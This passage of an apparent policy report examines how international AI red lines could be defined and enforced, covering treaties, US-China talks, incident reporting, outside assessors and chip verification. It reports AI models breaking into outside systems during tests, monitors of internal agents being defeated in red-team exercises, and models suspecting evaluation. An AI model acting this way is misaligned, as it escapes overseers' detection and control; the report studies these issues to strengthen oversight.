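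Only one of the 127 prohibitions identified concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions deal with manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. More than half of the prohibitions outside these areas concern loss of control, and nearly three-quarters of these come from the United Arab Emirates.

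The governments that address loss of control have not agreed on what to forbid. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. No two of these texts share a threshold, and no ban in the dataset specifies the capability level that triggers it. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with only a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

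Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to the laws that governments already had. Legislators could easily add AI to existing statutes on child abuse images or online safety, and had no comparable statute for a system that escapes its developer. This explanation is convincing, but it also means that the counts exaggerate the gap in one respect, because the dataset leaves out general laws that do not address AI. Making a nerve agent, for example, is already a crime in most countries, with or without a chatbot's help. Such laws punish the person who makes the weapon but seldom put a duty on the developer whose model provided the instructions.

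The study also excludes defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules, and its sample was not random. It concludes that other governments could close gaps in their own laws before any treaty exists. That is still sensible, since they would need those laws to carry out a treaty.

### Why some older treaties worked

Three older treaties have been enforced by quite different means.

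| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1970 | 1989 |
| Main duty | Destroy chemical weapons and never make them | States without nuclear weapons must not acquire them | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
| Who checks | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | IAEA inspectors | A committee that reviews national reports |
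| Main pressure on a violator | Suspension of rights; referral to the UN | Referral to the Security Council | Loss of trade rights or funding |
| Notice needed to withdraw | 90 days | Three months | One year, after at least four years under its limits |

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to a pure red line. Every party must declare its stocks and relevant factories, open them to inspectors and make the banned acts crimes under its own law. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory, although none has done so.

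Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its declaration was incomplete, and investigators later blamed its air force for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of one investigation in 2017. The other parties did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, when Bashar al-Assad's government had little reason to care about losing them.

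Deleting an AI model would be much harder to verify than destroying a tonne of sarin, which inspectors can watch burn in a furnace. Inspections would also be riskier for an AI company, since anyone with access to a model's weights might leak the most valuable thing it owns. Few businesses ever depended on selling nerve agents, but a model that could help someone make one may also be its developer's main product.

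Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting. IAEA inspectors measure a country's nuclear material and compare it with the country's records. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. If the agency's board finds a breach, it reports the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. The agency's board reported the country to the Security Council the following year, but a series of negotiations only delayed the programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. The inspectors had detected the problem, but governments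 did not act on the warning in time.

Nuclear inspectors track plutonium, and an AI treaty would need an equivalent to measure. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because it depends on specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors could trace. But a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models over time, because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing. By contrast, 8 kilograms of plutonium will make roughly the same bomb in ten years as it does now. Referring violations to the Security Council would also not work against the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, because both have a veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids that problem by applying its strictest duties to countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty on that model would leave out the developers it most needed to restrain.

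The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to get countries to join. Its parties agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries outside the agreement. A refrigerator manufacturer in a country that refused to join risked losing its supplies and its customers. Richer parties also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to alternatives. Every country eventually joined.

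The most serious known violation of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Reported production had fallen to zero by 2010, but in 2018 scientists announced that emissions had been rising for several years. Others soon traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The protocol's ban on trade with non-parties did not apply, because China was a party. Scientists found the violation by measuring the air, after national reports had failed to reveal it. Air measurements would not detect an illegal AI training run, because it leaves no such trace.

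Restrictions on trade in AI chips could work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and few companies can make the best chips. But chemical firms had substitutes for CFCs, while governments and companies have no substitute for what a frontier model gives them. China is also developing its own chips. In November, President Trump said that if Americans do not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

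### The United States and China

Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the UN on 22 September (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation" (Hindustan Times, *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*). He opposes regulation because he believes that America is at least a year ahead and that other countries want rules in order to catch up.

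Trump has been more willing to make arrangements with China alone. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), when Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. But Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

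An incident channel could matter if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether the US government was attacking it. The channel works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

In Shenzhen the two presidents went a little further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He then described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The narrower rule might not apply to a single drone strike, which the first version would cover. What counts as involvement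 is also unclear, since a soldier who switches on an autonomous weapon in the morning is, in a sense, involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. American diplomats were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week, which suggests that Washington does not regard its promise to Xi as a legal limit. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, again without details. For now these are only declarations of intent, though they show that Trump will discuss limits with the one country he considers a serious rival.

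China's government has expressed more support for international rules. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Joint limits would suit a country that is behind, as Trump suspects, but the offer may still be sincere, because the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control.

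China has been much less forthcoming about limits on its armed forces. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it classed autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if, among other things, they were impossible to switch off. Almost no army would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would be easy to accept and would change very little.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

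10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails could fairly easily become enforceable duties if they set a deadline for reports and gave inspectors a right of access. The first needs much more work. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A strict version of the first guardrail would therefore stop much more capable models altogether,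 as strict prior approval would. The fourth is an aspiration, so no inspector could identify a breach of it.

Burnham has not proposed a treaty. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations by consensus, and the group has no permanent staff to check whether its members keep them. Britain can offer expertise. Its AI institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent and plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments could write those standards into their own laws without waiting for the compact, and Britain could go first by applying them to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

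The compact would need the agreement of Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham could instead seek signatures from willing governments, as Canada did with landmines. But a country can give up its own landmines without anyone else's help, whereas most of the willing governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain. Burnham has also acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027, which is almost a year after the *Global Call*'s deadline for an agreement.

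## How a breach is defined and detected

In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems during a hacking test. Anthropic, the model's developer, did not discover the break-in until August, so no regulator or court could have acted on it before then, however clear its authority.

A precise rule and a way to detect a breach, two of the six parts of an enforceable limit, are hard to get for limits on AI behaviour, especially a limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

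### Rewriting a principle as a test

The rule "No AI may improve itself without human authorisation" is hard to apply to a real company because "authorisation" is undefined. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use an unreleased model, known as Model 2, to write software and generate training data. If an engineer's general instruction counts as authorisation, Anthropic complies, but so would a company whose engineer told a model to build a better successor by any means and then left it unsupervised. If each improvement needs its own approval, Anthropic may be breaching the limit every day.

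A legislator could first define the improvement as training: "No AI system may train a model unless a named employee has approved the training run in writing." An inspector could then compare the company's training records with the signed approvals. But the rule would not cover improvements that need no training, and an AI agent can become much more capable by writing itself better tools or instructions.

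The next version could say who must obey and set a compute threshold: "No developer may start a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations until a named officer has reviewed what AI contributed to it and approved it in writing." This is easier to enforce because few runs are that large and the officer can be held to account. But it permits any number of smaller runs, through which a model could improve step by step. The signature also doesn't show that the officer understood the code, and if AI wrote most of it, they may not have.

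A third approach measures the result: "A developer must pause if its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI began to speed up research." This rule covers better tools and small runs as well as large ones. But it no longer requires authorisation, and a regulator could apply it only after the acceleration had happened.

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold much like this third version. SiliconANGLE quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly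 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

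METR's range for the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide for a regulator to prove that the pace had at least doubled or for a developer to prove that it had not. Whichever side had the burden of proof would therefore lose. A legislator who wrote this threshold into law would need to assign that burden and fix the method of measurement, as well as choose the number. Anthropic can change its threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version among the changes since the previous report.

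### What AI researchers think of red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether limits on automated AI research could work. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

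Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were divided on whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw three obstacles:

- **Specification.** A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, drifts away from the danger it is supposed to represent. Self-improvement is also hard to define, since even a program that makes other software run faster could count.
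- **Verification and enforcement.** One researcher at a frontier company expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Others thought it would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
- **Timing and competition.** A limit that applies too early could block useful work, and one that applies too late would be useless.

A former researcher at a frontier AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a fair argument for a crude rule, because a company cannot negotiate an exception to a fixed numerical limit.

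Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Their preference makes sense when nobody knows which threshold matters, but a report stops nothing unless an official can act on it. The models that most need transparency may also be the hardest to get information about. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

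The sample was small and not random, and people with strong views may have been more likely to agree to an interview. A single author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude helped sort participants into them. The interviews took place before the break-ins of 2026 and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so some participants might answer differently now.

### Incident reports

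The EU and California already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The AI Act requires only that reports come "without undue delay". The deadlines below are from the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's definition |
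| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |

Whether the Hugging Face break-in counts as a breach depends on the definition used. It was plausibly a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, though OpenAI could argue that the AI Act does not cover tests of unreleased models. In California, OpenAI probably had no duty to report it, because nobody was hurt. California's deception category might apply if the agents had misled OpenAI's monitors, but the state would also have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, but it would not apply to an incident outside the definition.

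A deadline also starts only once the company knows about the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how long that can take. The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, which led it to disclose three break-ins on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January break-in. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

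Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

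The search was thorough, but Anthropic began it only after a rival's disclosure and found the fourth case partly because an outsider had asked for records. A law that required developers to search their logs regularly would improve detection more than a shorter deadline would. Regulators would still depend on the quality of the search, since no agency could read 481 million transcripts by hand and Anthropic used its own model to read the suspicious ones.

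Regulators learned of these incidents mainly from the companies, although the European Commission, which reportedly plans formal investigations, heard of some from the press. The UK's AI Security Institute learned of one incident more directly, because Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during the institute's own testing. A public body that runs its own tests can detect misbehavior without relying on a company to report it, but only if the misbehavior occurs during those tests.

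Employees are another source. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was some form of improper information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make colleagues more reluctant to talk. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but does not mention outside assessors.

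### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can look for problems that a developer missed or would prefer not to report. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

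In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to give assessors access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
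| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; substantive talks with others must involve OpenAI |
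| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account of a near miss that left no written record might never reach the public.

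OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine alignment tests for about six weeks and cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an enforcer would most want to know.

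OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio.

Anthropic gives METR much better access, but its terms for other evaluators are stricter. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they let it use their models for free. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that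 Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish its findings.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what an outside reviewer can contribute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's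 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

That basis for a low rating is worrying because it will weaken as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues did their review under older terms, using only Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it allowed it without redactions. But no law requires Anthropic to fix the weaknesses they found, or requires a regulator to read the review.

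Assessors can also test the company's monitoring directly. In work published in October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had in a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. An enforcer relying on either company's logs would want to know about such gaps before treating a log that shows no breach as evidence of compliance.

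Another problem with testing the models themselves is that they often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation.

### Counting chips and computing power

Most of the evidence described so far comes from inside the company. A large training run also leaves evidence outside the company, because it needs thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

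Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a developer achieves 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 such chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 30,000) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

The data centre would draw about 42 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. Satellites can photograph a building of that size, and the electricity company would know about it. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 300 chips for the same period, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building and draw less than half a megawatt.

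Small training runs become more important as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to monitor many more companies and universities. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, identifies this tension and calls for thresholds that change over time.

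Counting chips helps even less with models that already exist. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads openly published ones, needs only enough chips to run the model, not to train it. Proving that every copy of a model has been deleted is no easier for an inspector than for a court that orders a company to delete it.

Breaches of a limit on self-improvement are hard to detect because chips running thousands of AI agents doing research look much like chips used to answer customers' questions, at least from outside the building. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic had would still not know how many it was using to help build the next Claude.

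Several methods of verification are available today, though none of them reveals what a model is learning. Governments can examine chip sales and export licences, and inspectors can visit a data centre and count its hardware. Cloud companies know from their billing how many chips each customer rents. The experts in London suggested requiring these companies to keep logs of large AI workloads for regulators. Nvidia has developed optional software that can help establish where a chip is, which could expose smuggling, and some recent chips can produce a signed record of the basic software they are running.

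Developers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their training records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the records. The technique is decades old and widely used. It would stop a company from secretly rewriting its logs after an accident, but it could not show that the original logs were complete.

Methods that would show how a company used its chips have mostly not been put into practice. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check that the saved snapshots matched the record, and rerun parts of the training to confirm that the record was genuine.

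Random checks can be surprisingly efficient. If 1% of a developer's chips had worked on a forbidden run and inspectors examined 300 chips, the chance of finding at least one of the guilty ones would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks barely depends on how many chips the developer owns. But the calculation assumes that the snapshots are tamper-proof and that inspectors have a complete list of chips. Nobody has built such a system into commercial AI chips at scale, and millions of chips already in use lack it. A government that wanted to cheat could also keep some chips off the list, so inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory, as nuclear inspectors track plutonium.
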